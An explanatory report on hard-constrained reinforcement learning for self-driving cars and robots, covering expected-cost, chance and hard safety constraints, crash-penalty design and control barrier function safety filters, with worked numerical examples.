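# Hard-constrained reinforcement learning in self-driving cars and robots

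## What is hard-constrained reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and changes its behaviour to score higher in future. *Hard-constrained* reinforcement learning adds a condition that must hold at every moment of every run, even if breaking it would earn a higher score. Researchers usually study it with physical machines in mind, especially self-driving cars and robots, and they borrow heavily from control theory, the older engineering discipline of steering physical systems. In *Safe Learning in Robotics*, Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) explain that control theory starts from a model of the machine, about which engineers can prove things, while reinforcement learning starts from data, which makes it adaptable but leaves it short of formal guarantees.

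### A car that learns to follow another car

Suppose a car has to learn to follow the car in front along a single lane. The car's *state* at each moment is the set of facts that matter for what happens next. In *Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow* (2026), the state consists of the car's own speed, its speed relative to the car in front, the gap from bumper to bumper and a safe time gap. An *action* is a choice the system can make, in this case an acceleration. *Knowledge-Data-Dual-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Control in Mixed Traffic* (2026) allows accelerations from −5 to +5 metres per second squared, and the system chooses a new one every tenth of a second.

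The *reward* is the score, and a designer has to write the formula for it. *Integrated Automated Car Following and Lane-changing control* (2026) uses a formula that rewards the car for keeping a constant time gap to the car ahead. The reward is minus the square of the difference between the car's actual speed and the speed at which it would have the desired time gap. Suppose the designer wants a time gap of 2 seconds, plus 5 metres of space at standstill. At a gap of 45 metres, the desired speed is (45 − 5) / 2 = 20 metres per second. A car driving at that speed scores 0, the best possible score, and a car driving at 23 metres per second scores −9.

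A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, by which the system chooses its next action from what it observes. A *run* is one attempt at the task. In *Integrating AIRL-Based Reward Estimation into a Control Method Using Fuzzy Inference* (2026) a run lasts 110 seconds. The following car has 80 of them to bring the gap into a target range and must then hold it there, and a gap below zero, which means a rear-end collision, ends the run on the spot. The rewards of a run add up to its *return*, and learning is the search for the policy π with the highest expected return:

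$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $r$ is the reward, and γ is a discount factor, at most 1, that makes later rewards count for less. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ means the average over all runs the policy could produce.

The car isn't told which accelerations are good, so it has to try some that look worse than its current best choice, because one of them may turn out better. This is called *exploration*. *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning* (Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame, 2024) points out that a learner may well take unsafe actions while it explores, in search of more reward later. For example, the simplest way for the car to learn that it shouldn't accelerate hard ten metres behind a lorry is to try it.

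### Limits on the average

A simpler alternative is to put a large penalty for collisions into the reward, which sometimes works. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) taught a simulated humanoid robot to squat without dropping too low. An ordinary algorithm with a safety penalty did about as well as their constrained method, provided the penalty had the right weight. That weight varied a great deal from task to task, and they saw no clear way to choose it in advance.

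So most researchers keep safety out of the reward and count it separately, as a *cost*. The standard framework for this is the *constrained Markov decision process*, which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. The task is to

$$\text{maximise } J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, c(s_t, a_t)\Big] \le d$$

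where $c$ is the cost of a single step and $d$ is a limit that the designer sets. This is an *expected-cost constraint*: it caps the average amount of violation over many runs. (A *violation* is any moment at which the system is outside the set of states that the designer has declared safe.)

The formula is popular largely because cost has the same mathematical form as reward, so the algorithms that estimate one can estimate the other. A common method multiplies the cost by a weight and subtracts it from the reward, raising the weight while the average cost is above $d$ and lowering it once the average falls below. The policy can then still commit violations when they gain more reward than the weighted cost takes away.

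The following example uses invented figures to show what that permits. The car incurs a cost of 1 for every tenth of a second it spends less than 5 metres behind the vehicle ahead, with $d = 1$ and no discounting.

| Run | Smallest gap | Steps under 5 m (cost) | Safe at every step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 m | 0 | yes |
| 2 | 9 m | 0 | yes |
| 3 | 11 m | 0 | yes |
| 4 | 12 m | 0 | yes |
| 5 | collision | 5 | no |
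| Average | | 1 | |

If the pattern continues over a long series of runs, this policy satisfies the constraint even though it drives into the car in front in one run out of five. A crash adds little cost because a car closing at 10 metres per second covers the last 5 metres in half a second, and then the run ends. A policy that lets the gap shrink to 4.8 metres for two steps in every run, but never hits anything, has an average cost of 2 and violates the constraint.

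A designer can repair that absurdity by penalizing a collision far more than a small gap, but the formula still relies on an average. Li, Kim and Herbert (2026) note in *Safe Score Matching* that single runs can violate the safety condition even under the best policy the formula allows. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) illustrates the spread between runs with a toy problem in which one action brings a unit of reward and a unit of damage, and the other stops the damage. If damage is capped at 5 units in every run, the best policy incurs exactly 5 each time. If only the average is capped at 5, the best policy in effect tosses a weighted coin at each step, which works out to more than 5 units of damage in about a third of all runs and 20 or more in about one run in forty.

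### Limits at every step

The hard form of the problem drops the average from the safety condition. Describe the safe set by a function $h$ that is zero or more in every safe state and negative everywhere else. For the car, $h$ could be the gap minus 5 metres. The task is now to

$$\text{maximise } J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(s_t) \ge 0 \text{ at every step } t \text{ of every run}$$

and run 5 in the table disqualifies the policy outright. Kushwaha and colleagues give the same condition as their driving example, a minimum distance that the car must keep at all times.

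An expected-cost constraint averages cost over the steps of a run and over runs, and a designer can remove either kind of averaging without removing the other. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven versions of the safety condition, including a cap on the cost at each step, averaged over runs, and a cap on the total cost of every run. This report calls a constraint hard only if it limits the cost at every step of every run. Wachi and colleagues acknowledge that hard constraints usually reduce performance, because a stricter condition leaves fewer policies to choose from.

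In theory, setting the limit to $d = 0$ turns the expected-cost constraint into a hard one. Costs are never negative, so if their average is zero, every run must have zero cost (strictly, with probability one). Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with several standard algorithms on Safety Gym, a widely used set of simulated test tasks, and none of them converged to a violation-free policy. They attribute this to the algorithms learning about danger only from the penalty that follows it. If a policy stopped violating the constraint, the algorithm would stop receiving penalties and gradually lose what it had learned about where the danger lies.

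From some states, no sequence of actions can satisfy a hard constraint. For example, the car may be travelling at 20 metres per second with a stationary vehicle 30 metres ahead. The gap is well above the 5-metre minimum, so the state counts as safe, but the car needs 40 metres to stop at its maximum braking of 5 metres per second squared. The designer therefore needs an *invariant set*, a part of the safe set that the system, once inside, can always stay in using its available actions.

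Posing a problem with a hard constraint does not guarantee that the trained policy will satisfy it. Li and colleagues pose a hard constraint, but their algorithm learns from data which states and actions are dangerous, and what it learns is approximate. They therefore measure the trained policy's safety by experiment and do not claim to guarantee it.

### Chance constraints and the three safety levels

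Between the average and the absolute lies the *chance constraint*, which accepts a violation with a probability of at most δ. Mestres and colleagues write it for a whole run:

$$\Pr\big(h(s_t) \ge 0 \text{ at every step of the run}\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

If δ is 0.01, at most one run in a hundred may contain a violation of any length. The policy in the table violates the constraint in one run in five, which is 20 times that limit.

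An expected-cost limit can enforce a chance constraint if it is tight enough. The probability that a run contains at least one unsafe step is never larger than the average number of unsafe steps per run, so a policy that averages 0.01 unsafe steps meets δ = 0.01. But a policy can meet the chance constraint and still exceed that cost limit. If one run in a hundred contains fifty unsafe steps and the rest contain none, the average is 0.5. Mestres and colleagues found that training directly on the chance constraint tended to stall, possibly because each run gives the algorithm only a single yes or no to learn from, so they trained on a suitably tight cost limit instead.

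Brunke and colleagues define three levels of safety, which much of the later literature uses. At Level III, the system is guaranteed to satisfy the constraint at every time step. At Level II, it satisfies the constraint with probability at least $p$, which is equivalent to Level III when $p = 1$. At Level I, a penalty or a limit on expected total cost only encourages safety. The constrained Markov decision process, the standard framework of the field, is therefore at Level I. The same machine can meet different levels for different constraints. For example, the car's software can cut off any acceleration beyond the permitted range, which makes that limit hard, while the constraint on distance to the car ahead stays at Level I.

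Their Level II applies to each time step separately, so its probability of safety means little without the number of steps in a run. A 110-second run with ten decisions a second has 1,100 steps. If each step were safe with probability 0.999, independently of the others, only about a third of runs would be safe throughout. Real violations tend to cluster, so the true share of safe runs would be higher.

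Papers also use "hard" and "soft" inconsistently. *POLICEd RL* (Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr, 2024) calls expected-cost constraints "soft". Kushwaha and colleagues, in their survey, use "hard" both for limits that apply at every step and for ordinary expected-cost limits. Readers therefore need the formula to know what a paper means by "hard constraint".

### During learning, or only afterwards

These formulas don't specify when the constraint has to hold. Wachi and colleagues divide the algorithms into those that aim for safety once learning has converged and those that also try to guarantee it during training. How strict a constraint is doesn't determine when it applies. *POLICEd RL*, by Bouvier and colleagues, guarantees a hard constraint, but only for the finished policy. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires every policy tried during training to meet the limit (with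 high probability), but the limit is on expected cost, so a single run may still exceed it. Guerrier and colleagues include enforcement during training in their definition of "hard", which would exclude *POLICEd RL*.

The importance of safety during training depends on where the system learns. A crash in a simulator only means restarting the simulation. Learning from recorded data is also harmless, as Wachi and colleagues observe, because the system does not act while it learns. When a real car or robot learns by exploring, its mistakes can damage the machine and might also injure a bystander.

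Most developers would therefore rather make the mistakes in simulation, but simulators differ from the real world, a mismatch called the *simulation-to-reality gap*. Mestres and colleagues tried to bridge it by randomly varying friction and sensor error when training a humanoid robot, and drag and command delay when training a small drone. They then ran the finished policies on the machines with no further learning. Even so, if a policy never leaves the safe set in the simulator, that shows only that it is safe in the simulator. Guerrier and colleagues add that if the surroundings keep changing, the machine has to keep learning after deployment, which means it keeps exploring.

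Engineers in this field use "barrier" for two different tools. A *control barrier function* is a function of the state that determines which actions, at each moment, will keep the machine in an invariant set, so it restricts what the machine may do next. A *log barrier* is a penalty that grows without limit as a constraint's boundary comes near, and it restricts how a training algorithm may update the policy.

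## Why are self-driving cars and robots the usual examples?

Barriers of either kind make a learning system harder to build and usually reduce its performance. Researchers who propose them therefore have to explain why a limit on average cost isn't enough, and they usually use a car or a robot as the example.

### How the argument developed

The early examples were more mixed. García and Fernández (2012), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, tested an algorithm on parking a car, balancing a pole, hovering a helicopter and managing a business. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2015), their later overview, notes that in many papers "risk" meant only that returns varied a lot from run to run and had nothing to do with physical damage.

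When the survey discusses physical damage, its main example is a helicopter. If it learns to hover by trying random actions, it may crash constantly, and it can't recover from a crash on its own. A learner that starts with no outside knowledge must visit a dangerous state before it can label it as such, and the visit may wreck the machine or injure someone. García and Fernández also object that limits on expected values don't prevent fatal consequences in the short term, and that the right threshold is hard to choose.

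Amodei and colleagues brought the problem to a wider audience in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). They observed that real projects often get by with a hard-coded rule, such as one that makes a robot helicopter ignore its policy and climb whenever it comes too close to the ground. This works when only a few things can go wrong and the designer knows all of them. They doubted that anyone could write such rules for a system running a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation.

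By 2019 the argument included harm to people as well as damage to hardware. *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions* (Cheng, Orosz and colleagues, 2019) says that an unsafe policy could damage the machine or harm a human, and that a real machine would probably break before it learned a good policy. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced the simulated test tasks of that name, describes a factory robot arm that flails at random when it starts learning to assemble parts and could hit people working nearby.

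Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) make the fullest recent case for hard constraints in *SB-TRPO*. They accept expected-cost constraints for resources such as battery charge, where a robot can safely use a little more than planned. But they write that robots near people "cannot afford collisions", and that for such systems "there is no meaningful notion of an 'acceptable' amount of catastrophic failure". Bouvier and colleagues give the related example of collision avoidance between aircraft, and Krasowski (2024) includes ships in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the examples of a robot that learns by repeatedly crashing and a network controller that exceeds its permitted delay.

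Wagner and colleagues move rather quickly from violations to catastrophic failures, though. A *catastrophic failure* is an outcome that cannot be undone and that no later reward makes up for, such as a death, a serious injury or a destroyed machine. One of their examples is a car that breaks a distance limit, but most such breaches hurt nobody. Designers put the hard constraint on distance because the car can measure and control it before anything irreversible happens.

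Not everyone in the field agrees that the limit should be zero. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) permits violations up to a set probability. OpenAI recommended that the designer of a self-driving car choose an acceptable collision rate before training and let the algorithm meet it.

### Why a low average may not be enough

The argument against allowing an acceptable rate of violations starts from the fact that some harms are irreversible. Averaging over runs makes sense for quantities such as fuel or battery charge, where good runs can make up for bad ones, but a thousand safe trips don't make up for killing a pedestrian.

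Exploration makes this worse. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) repeats an example from Amodei and colleagues, in which a cleaning robot looking for a quicker way to mop might put the mop into an electrical outlet. But this part of the argument has lost some force. In 2019 the Safety Gym paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, predicted that training would shift from simulation to the real world, because simulators would struggle to model things like human behaviour. Five years later Krasowski reported that developers still trained and tested such systems mainly in simulation. Wagner and colleagues assume that crashes during training do no harm. If that is true, the case for hard constraints has to rest on how the trained policy behaves. Krasowski argues, however, that a system able to learn safely in the real world would perform better, because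 of the gap between simulation and reality.

A self-driving car also puts people at risk who didn't choose to ride in it, such as a cyclist in the next lane. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, count pedestrians, cyclists and nearby residents among the people whose interests a driving system should reflect. A single average hides who gains and who loses when passengers arrive sooner but someone else may be injured. Lack of consent is a reason for a strict limit on risk, but it doesn't show that the limit must be zero. Human drivers also impose risks on pedestrians without their consent, and the law doesn't require those risks to be zero.

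Finally, developers copy one policy onto many machines. Suppose the limit is one collision per 10,000 trips and the policy meets it exactly. Someone who takes two trips a day would have a collision about once in 14 years, which may sound tolerable. A fleet that makes 500,000 trips a week would have

$$500{,}000 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} = 50 \text{ collisions a week,}$$

or 2,600 a year. To bring that down to one a year, the limit would have to be one collision per 26 million trips.

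These collisions might also resemble one another. If the policy misjudges a particular kind of junction in low sun, every car in the fleet misjudges it, whereas human drivers make a wider variety of mistakes. A hard constraint that holds would prevent all 50 collisions. But developers copy the constraint too, so if it relies on a false assumption about braking on wet roads, every car is unprotected in the same situations. An advantage of copying is that a single correction can repair the whole fleet.

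### Can a large enough penalty replace the constraint?

Penalizing crashes heavily, instead of setting a hard limit on them, may not prevent reckless driving. OpenAI describes a car that earns money for each completed trip and pays a fixed fine for each collision. If the pay per trip is high enough, reckless driving can be the most profitable policy.

Suppose the car earns one point for every minute it saves and loses 1,000 points if it crashes. A bolder policy saves two minutes per trip by accepting smaller gaps in traffic, and it adds one crash per 1,000 trips. The expected change in score per trip is

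$$2 - \frac{1}{1{,}000} \times 1{,}000 = +1$$

so the algorithm should choose the bolder policy. Over 10,000 trips it gains 20,000 points in time and loses 10,000 points in ten crashes. The penalty has to exceed 2,000 points before the cautious policy wins.

The designer can raise the penalty, but rarer crashes require a higher penalty, which makes the scores the algorithm learns from noisier. The table continues the example. Its last column gives the number of trips needed for the typical error in the average score to fall to one point, half the advantage the algorithm is trying to measure.

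| Extra crashes | Penalty that cancels a 2-point gain | Typical spread of scores per trip | Trips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 trips | 2,000 | 63 | 4,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 trips | 20,000 | 200 | 40,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 trips | 2,000,000 | 2,000 | 4,000,000 |

In the bottom row, an algorithm that updates its policy after every 10,000 trips would have no crashes in its data for 99 updates out of 100. In the other update, a single crash would lower the average by 200 points, and the algorithm would respond to it far more strongly than to anything else it had learned.

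Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, derive the general form. If ordinary trips score between −1 and 1 and an accident has probability $p$, the accident penalty $r$ must be much larger than $1/p$. The variance of the return grows with $pr^2$, which is then also much larger than $1/p$. They conclude that safety should not depend on the learned part of the system. In their design, a learned policy sets driving goals for comfort, and a planner that does not learn turns these goals into a path under hard constraints.

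In practice, designers have set crash penalties far too low. Knox and colleagues examined the reward functions in published work on reinforcement learning for driving. For nine of them, they could compare a car that stays parked with one that drives halfway to its destination and crashes. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher score.

They then calculated how often a car could crash before the reward function favoured leaving it parked. With a 1,000-point penalty, suppose that a completed 10-kilometre trip earns 20 points, a crash at the halfway mark earns 10 points and then loses 1,000, and a parked car earns nothing. The car breaks even at one crash per 500 kilometres, and if it crashes any less often than that, driving scores higher than parking. None of the nine published functions demanded driving as safe as that of a drunk American aged 16 or 17, by Knox and colleagues' rough estimate.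 The strictest would have approved a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often. (One of the nine came from a racing video game, where crashes matter less.)

Many of these functions also ignored differences between crashes. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a flat penalty is the same for a bump at walking pace as for hitting a pedestrian at speed. The car also receives no penalty if it misses the pedestrian by a few centimetres.

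A very large penalty causes the opposite problem. With a penalty of 2 million points, the car in the example must drive a million kilometres per crash before driving scores better than parking. A car that still crashes every few kilometres will therefore learn to stay parked, and it can't get better at driving if it never moves. Wagner and colleagues report the same pattern for methods that adjust the penalty's weight during training, with small weights often leading to unsafe policies and large ones to policies that barely attempt the task. Knox and colleagues think designers can avoid this by starting from a reasonably good policy, or by raising the penalty gradually as the driving improves.

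The best theoretical defence of penalties is *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021). It proves that with a large enough finite penalty, the best policy avoids failure wherever failure is avoidable and is also the best of all safe policies. The proof covers deterministic systems, in which a given policy either crashes from a given starting state or doesn't, so there is never a tiny chance of a crash that a small saving in time could outweigh. On a real road, where other drivers behave unpredictably, even a careful policy has some chance of crashing, and a saving in time can outweigh the penalty for a small increase in that chance.

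Even in the deterministic case, Massiani and colleagues say, designers often can't calculate the smallest sufficient penalty, which depends on the rewards, the machine's dynamics and the discount factor. Suppose a car makes ten decisions a second and crashes five seconds after a bad one. With a discount factor of 0.99, a 1,000-point penalty counts for about 605 points at the moment of the decision, but with a factor of 0.9 it counts for about 5. Choosing an enormous penalty as a precaution may cause poor exploration and numerical problems.

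Penalties sometimes work well. OpenAI found that, on its own test tasks, penalties with an adjustable weight did better than Constrained Policy Optimization, an algorithm designed to keep each update within an expected-cost limit. But with a car, nobody knows beforehand whether the penalty is large enough, and if it is too small, they would find out from crashes.

Stating the limit as a constraint doesn't solve the learning problem by itself. According to *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2025), expected-cost methods often have less to learn from as violations become rarer, the same problem Ma and colleagues had in Safety Gym. In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) responded to this problem by also giving a humanoid robot's policy feedback about safety during training, before any collision took place.

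### Cars and robots are dangerous in different ways

About 1.19 million people died on the world's roads in 2021, according to the World Health Organization. In the United States, road deaths have been around 40,000 a year. Robots cause far fewer deaths than road traffic does.

The contrast is weak evidence of how dangerous learned policies are. Human drivers caused nearly all of the road deaths, which is one of the main arguments for automating cars. Far fewer people spend time near industrial robots than near traffic, and a fence often separates them from the robots, so the low death toll doesn't show what would happen without fences.

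The following comparison uses round, illustrative figures. It assumes that all three machines brake at 5 metres per second squared.

| | Car | Factory arm | Humanoid robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving mass | 1,500 kg | 100 kg | 40 kg |
| Speed | 20 m/s | 2 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| Energy of motion | 300,000 J | 200 J | 45 J |
| Stopping distance | 40 m | 0.4 m | about 0.2 m |
| People nearby | anyone on or beside the road | workers, whom a fence can keep out | anyone in the same room |
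| After an emergency stop | may block a fast road | usually holds its position | may fall over |

Of these examples, the car has by far the most kinetic energy, and it has to start braking long before it reaches an obstacle. This makes it the clearest case for a constraint that accounts for future states. A car can nearly always brake, but stopping in a fast lane is also dangerous.

The case for hard-constrained learning is weakest for the factory arm. OpenAI concedes that a fence, or a switch that cuts the power when someone approaches, can keep people safe from such an arm. These simple measures are not enough when a robot has to work among people.

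A humanoid robot moves slowly, but it can't safely switch off. If it loses power and its centre of mass drops 60 centimetres, the fall releases about 235 joules, five times its kinetic energy at walking speed. Yang and colleagues stress that noisy sensors and complicated dynamics make humanoids especially vulnerable to unsafe commands, and that one such command could damage the robot and its surroundings. The problem is worse for a helicopter, which can stop by hovering, but only while its rotor is powered.

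### Constraints that are easy to write down

Cars and robots are also popular because they are convenient examples. Their dangers involve distances, speeds and angles, which a designer can turn into a constraint in one line, as with the car's 5-metre gap. Four robotics researchers treat this as an advantage in Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021). They write that engineers often know how a robot moves and can put collision avoidance and joint limits into formulas for the learning system to use.

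Many other serious risks don't have this form. The household robot described by Amodei and colleagues might clean an office with a harsh product used on factory floors, or try to wash a pet. A wrong medical diagnosis can be as irreversible as a crash, but no instrument measures how close a system is to making one. Cars and robots are prominent in this literature partly because the available mathematics is easiest to apply to them, so their prominence is poor evidence that they need hard constraints more than other systems do.

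The choice of test tasks probably reinforces this. One of the three robots in Safety Gym is called "Car", but it is a simple simulated machine with two driven wheels and a free-rolling third one, and being unsafe means running into clutter. Wagner and colleagues motivate their work with the examples of robots near people and cars in traffic, then test their algorithm on Safety Gymnasium, another set of simulated tasks. Results on these tasks can show that an algorithm respects a constraint somebody has already written down, but not that the constraint captures what makes driving dangerous.

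Even for cars, a distance limit covers only part of what people mean by safe. Krasowski remarks that humans understand "never collide" intuitively, but that formalizing it is often tedious. If the definition is too loose, standing still may be the only action a computer can verify as safe at a busy junction. A proper definition may also have to include the traffic rules. Some accidents also have causes outside the controller. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) discusses two accidents, including a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016. American investigators expected the technology to fail sometimes, and in both cases they blamed the lack of adequate safety measures around it.

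Still, self-driving cars are a convenient example because their motion is easy to predict. An engineer who knows the speeds of two cars can calculate how quickly the gap between them will shrink, and how much each possible acceleration would change that rate.

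## How does a control barrier function block an unsafe action?

A control barrier function turns that calculation into a limit on the car's acceleration. Each time the policy proposes an action, a *safety filter* calculates how quickly the action would use up the remaining margin of safety. If that is too quick, the filter replaces the action with the nearest acceptable one. The filter uses only the proposed action, the current state and a model of how the car moves, so it works the same way however the policy chose the action.

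### The barrier condition

The filter has to make the safe set, where $h(x) \ge 0$, *forward invariant*, meaning that a system that starts inside it never leaves. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to a theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s. The system can leave the set only if $h$ passes through zero and becomes negative, so the set is invariant exactly when $h$ is never falling at the boundary, where $h = 0$.

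Nagumo's condition is awkward as a rule for driving, because it places no limit on the car until the car is at the boundary. Some earlier barrier methods went to the other extreme and didn't let $h$ fall anywhere. Under that rule, a car with 100 metres to spare could never use any of them. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, use a condition between the two, which in its simplest form is

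$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha\, h(x)$$

where α is a positive number that the designer chooses. The margin may shrink, but only in proportion to what is left of it. With α = 0.5 per second and a margin of 4 metres, $h$ may fall by at most 2 metres per second. With 1 metre left it may fall by half a metre per second, and at the boundary it may not fall at all. In the worst case $h$ follows the curve $h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$, which gets ever closer to zero but never reaches it.

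If a disturbance pushes the system out of the set, $h$ becomes negative and the right-hand side becomes positive. The condition then requires $h$ to rise, which brings the system back.

A computer chooses a new action only at intervals, so reinforcement learning usually needs a version for separate time steps. Cheng and colleagues use

$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1 - \eta)\, h(s_t)$$

with η between 0 and 1. An action may use up at most a fraction η of the margin in one step. If η is 0.05, a margin of 4 metres can shrink to 3.8 metres, then to 3.61, and so on. A positive number stays positive however often one multiplies it by 0.95, so the state stays inside. Setting η = 1 would let a single action use the whole margin, and η = 0 would forbid any loss.

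The two conditions are nearly the same for short time steps. Yang and colleagues prove, for a simple system whose action sets its velocity directly, that a step of length $\Delta t$ corresponds to $\eta = \alpha\,\Delta t$, plus an error that shrinks faster than the step. They consider steps of a hundredth of a second or less short enough in practice. Squires, Odom and Kira (2025), in *Barrier Function Overrides For Non-Convex Fixed Wing Flight Control and Self-Driving Cars*, cite a simulation that had to run at 200 steps per second to avoid collisions. They add that such short steps make reinforcement learning harder. The discrete condition applies only at the moments when the computer acts, so safety between those moments needs a separate argument.

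Control barrier functions get their name from the first versions, which grew to infinity at the boundary of the safe set. In their 2016 paper, Ames and colleagues build one from a logarithm, $B = -\log\frac{h}{1+h}$. It limits the car's actions, not the updates to its policy, although the name and the logarithm may suggest otherwise. In their simulations, using $h$ itself gave smoother commands than the logarithmic version.

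### The smallest change that makes an action safe

Many actions may satisfy the barrier condition, and the filter picks the one closest to the policy's proposal $u_\pi$:

$$u^* = \arg\min_{u \in U} \|u - u_\pi\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h(x) \cdot \big(f(x) + g(x)\,u\big) \ge -\alpha\, h(x)$$

Here $U$ is the set of actions the machine can perform, $f(x)$ describes how the state would change without control, and $g(x)$ describes how the action alters that change. The left-hand side of the condition is $dh/dt$, expanded to show how it depends on the action. If the proposed action already meets the condition, the filter leaves it unchanged.

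This is a *quadratic program*, which means it minimizes a squared distance subject to limits that are linear in the unknown. Computers solve small ones very quickly. Ames and colleagues report that such controllers have run on a human-sized walking robot and on scale-model cars at 200 to 1,000 cycles per second.

When the action has several parts, "closest" depends on how the designer measures distance. For a filter that can both steer and brake, the designer must decide how many degrees of steering count the same as one metre per second squared of braking, and changing that number changes the evasive manoeuvre. This choice affects comfort and performance but not safety, because every action that meets the condition keeps the car in the safe set.

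The limit that the barrier function $h$ places on the action is linear in the action only if the action has a proportional effect on the machine, which isn't true of an aircraft's bank angle, for example. In discrete time, the program that finds the closest safe action can be hard to solve even for a machine with linear dynamics, if $h$ has an awkward shape. Because solving it may take too long, Squires and colleagues settle for safe actions that are easier to compute.

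### A car approaching a slower car

A traditional rule for drivers is to keep a distance of "half the speedometer", so that a car travelling at 100 kilometres per hour stays 50 metres behind the next one. Ames and colleagues convert this to metres and seconds:

$$h = D - 1.8\,v$$

where $D$ is the gap and $v$ the car's own speed. The gap changes at the rate $v_l - v$, where $v_l$ is the speed of the car in front, and the speed changes at the rate $a$, the acceleration. Therefore

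$$\frac{dh}{dt} = v_l - v - 1.8\,a$$

and the barrier condition becomes a cap on the acceleration:

$$a \le \frac{v_l - v + \alpha h}{1.8}$$

Suppose the gap is 40 metres, the car is travelling at 20 metres per second and the car in front at 15. Then $h = 40 - 36 = 4$. With α = 0.5, the acceleration may be at most $(15 - 20 + 2)/1.8 = -1.67$ metres per second squared. If the policy proposes +1, the filter replaces it with −1.67, so the car brakes gently instead of speeding up. If the policy proposes −3, the filter leaves it unchanged because it is already below the limit.

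The following table shows what the filter does with the same proposal at other gaps, with both speeds unchanged.

| Gap | $h$ | Highest permitted acceleration | Policy proposes | Car carries out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 24 | +3.89 | +1 | +1 |
| 50 m | 14 | +1.11 | +1 | +1 |
| 45 m | 9 | −0.28 | +1 | −0.28 |
| 40 m | 4 | −1.67 | +1 | −1.67 |
| 36 m | 0 | −2.78 | +1 | −2.78 |

The filter first interferes at a gap of just under 50 metres and then gradually becomes stricter. Without it, an acceleration of +1 at 40 metres would use up the margin in about 0.6 seconds. This would violate the constraint, although the cars would still be about 37 metres apart.

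The designer uses α to control when the car starts braking. At the 40-metre gap, α = 0.2 would require braking at 2.33 metres per second squared, while α = 2 would allow the car to accelerate at up to 1.67 metres per second squared. A high α leaves the policy's actions unchanged for longer and postpones more of the braking. At the boundary, $h$ is zero, so α drops out of the formula and the required braking is the same for every value of α.

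If the computer acts every tenth of a second, the matching value of η is 0.05. For the 40-metre gap, the discrete condition then gives a cap of −1.62 instead of −1.67.

### A safe state with no safe action

Now suppose the car is travelling at 30 metres per second, or 108 kilometres per hour, towards a stationary obstacle 54 metres ahead. Here $h = 54 - 54 = 0$, so the state still belongs to the safe set. The barrier condition requires

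$$a \le \frac{0 - 30 + 0}{1.8} = -16.7$$

metres per second squared, but suppose the brakes can manage only 8. At that rate the car needs $30^2/(2 \times 8) = 56$ metres to stop, so it will hit the obstacle at about 6 metres per second, even if it brakes as hard as it can from this moment on.

The safe set isn't invariant because, like the earlier 5-metre rule, it doesn't account for the car's limited braking. To obey the 1.8-second rule until it stops, the car would have to start braking 69 metres from the obstacle. If it starts braking between 56 and 69 metres away, it can still avoid the obstacle but will break the rule before it stops.

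The remedy is a stricter $h$ that takes the brakes into account. In the appendix to their 2016 paper, Ames and colleagues derive one by assuming that the car in front brakes as hard as it can and that the following car responds at once with its own maximum braking. For a stationary obstacle and brakes of 8 metres per second squared, it becomes

$$h = D - 1.8\,v - \frac{(v - 14.4)^2}{16}$$

at speeds above 14.4 metres per second. (Below that speed the original rule is enough.) At 30 metres per second this function reaches zero at 69 metres, and there full braking satisfies the barrier condition exactly. In their own simulation they limited braking to a quarter of gravity for comfort. The car with the revised function began to brake earlier than the car with the original one, and it kept the 1.8-second gap throughout.

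Adjusting α can't repair a set that isn't invariant. In *On the Degree of Safety*, Lin, Pasqualetti and Egerstedt (2026) simulate a machine that has to stay between two walls and has limited acceleration. The safe set restricts its position but not its speed. When the filter runs out of permissible actions, they double the parameter that plays the role of α. The filter then finds actions for a while, but the machine still leaves the permitted region. Even maximum braking from the start would not have kept it inside. They repair the set by subtracting the braking distance, $v^2/(2u_{\max})$, from the distance to the wall.

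A filter can also be left with no allowed action even when the set is invariant. Lin and colleagues give the example of a system that drifts outwards fastest partway to the boundary and doesn't drift at all at the boundary. If α is too small, the condition requires the controls to slow the drift more than they can, even though the drift would have stopped by itself. Doubling α solves the problem here. They therefore recommend checking first whether the set is invariant, and adjusting $h$ or α only if it is.

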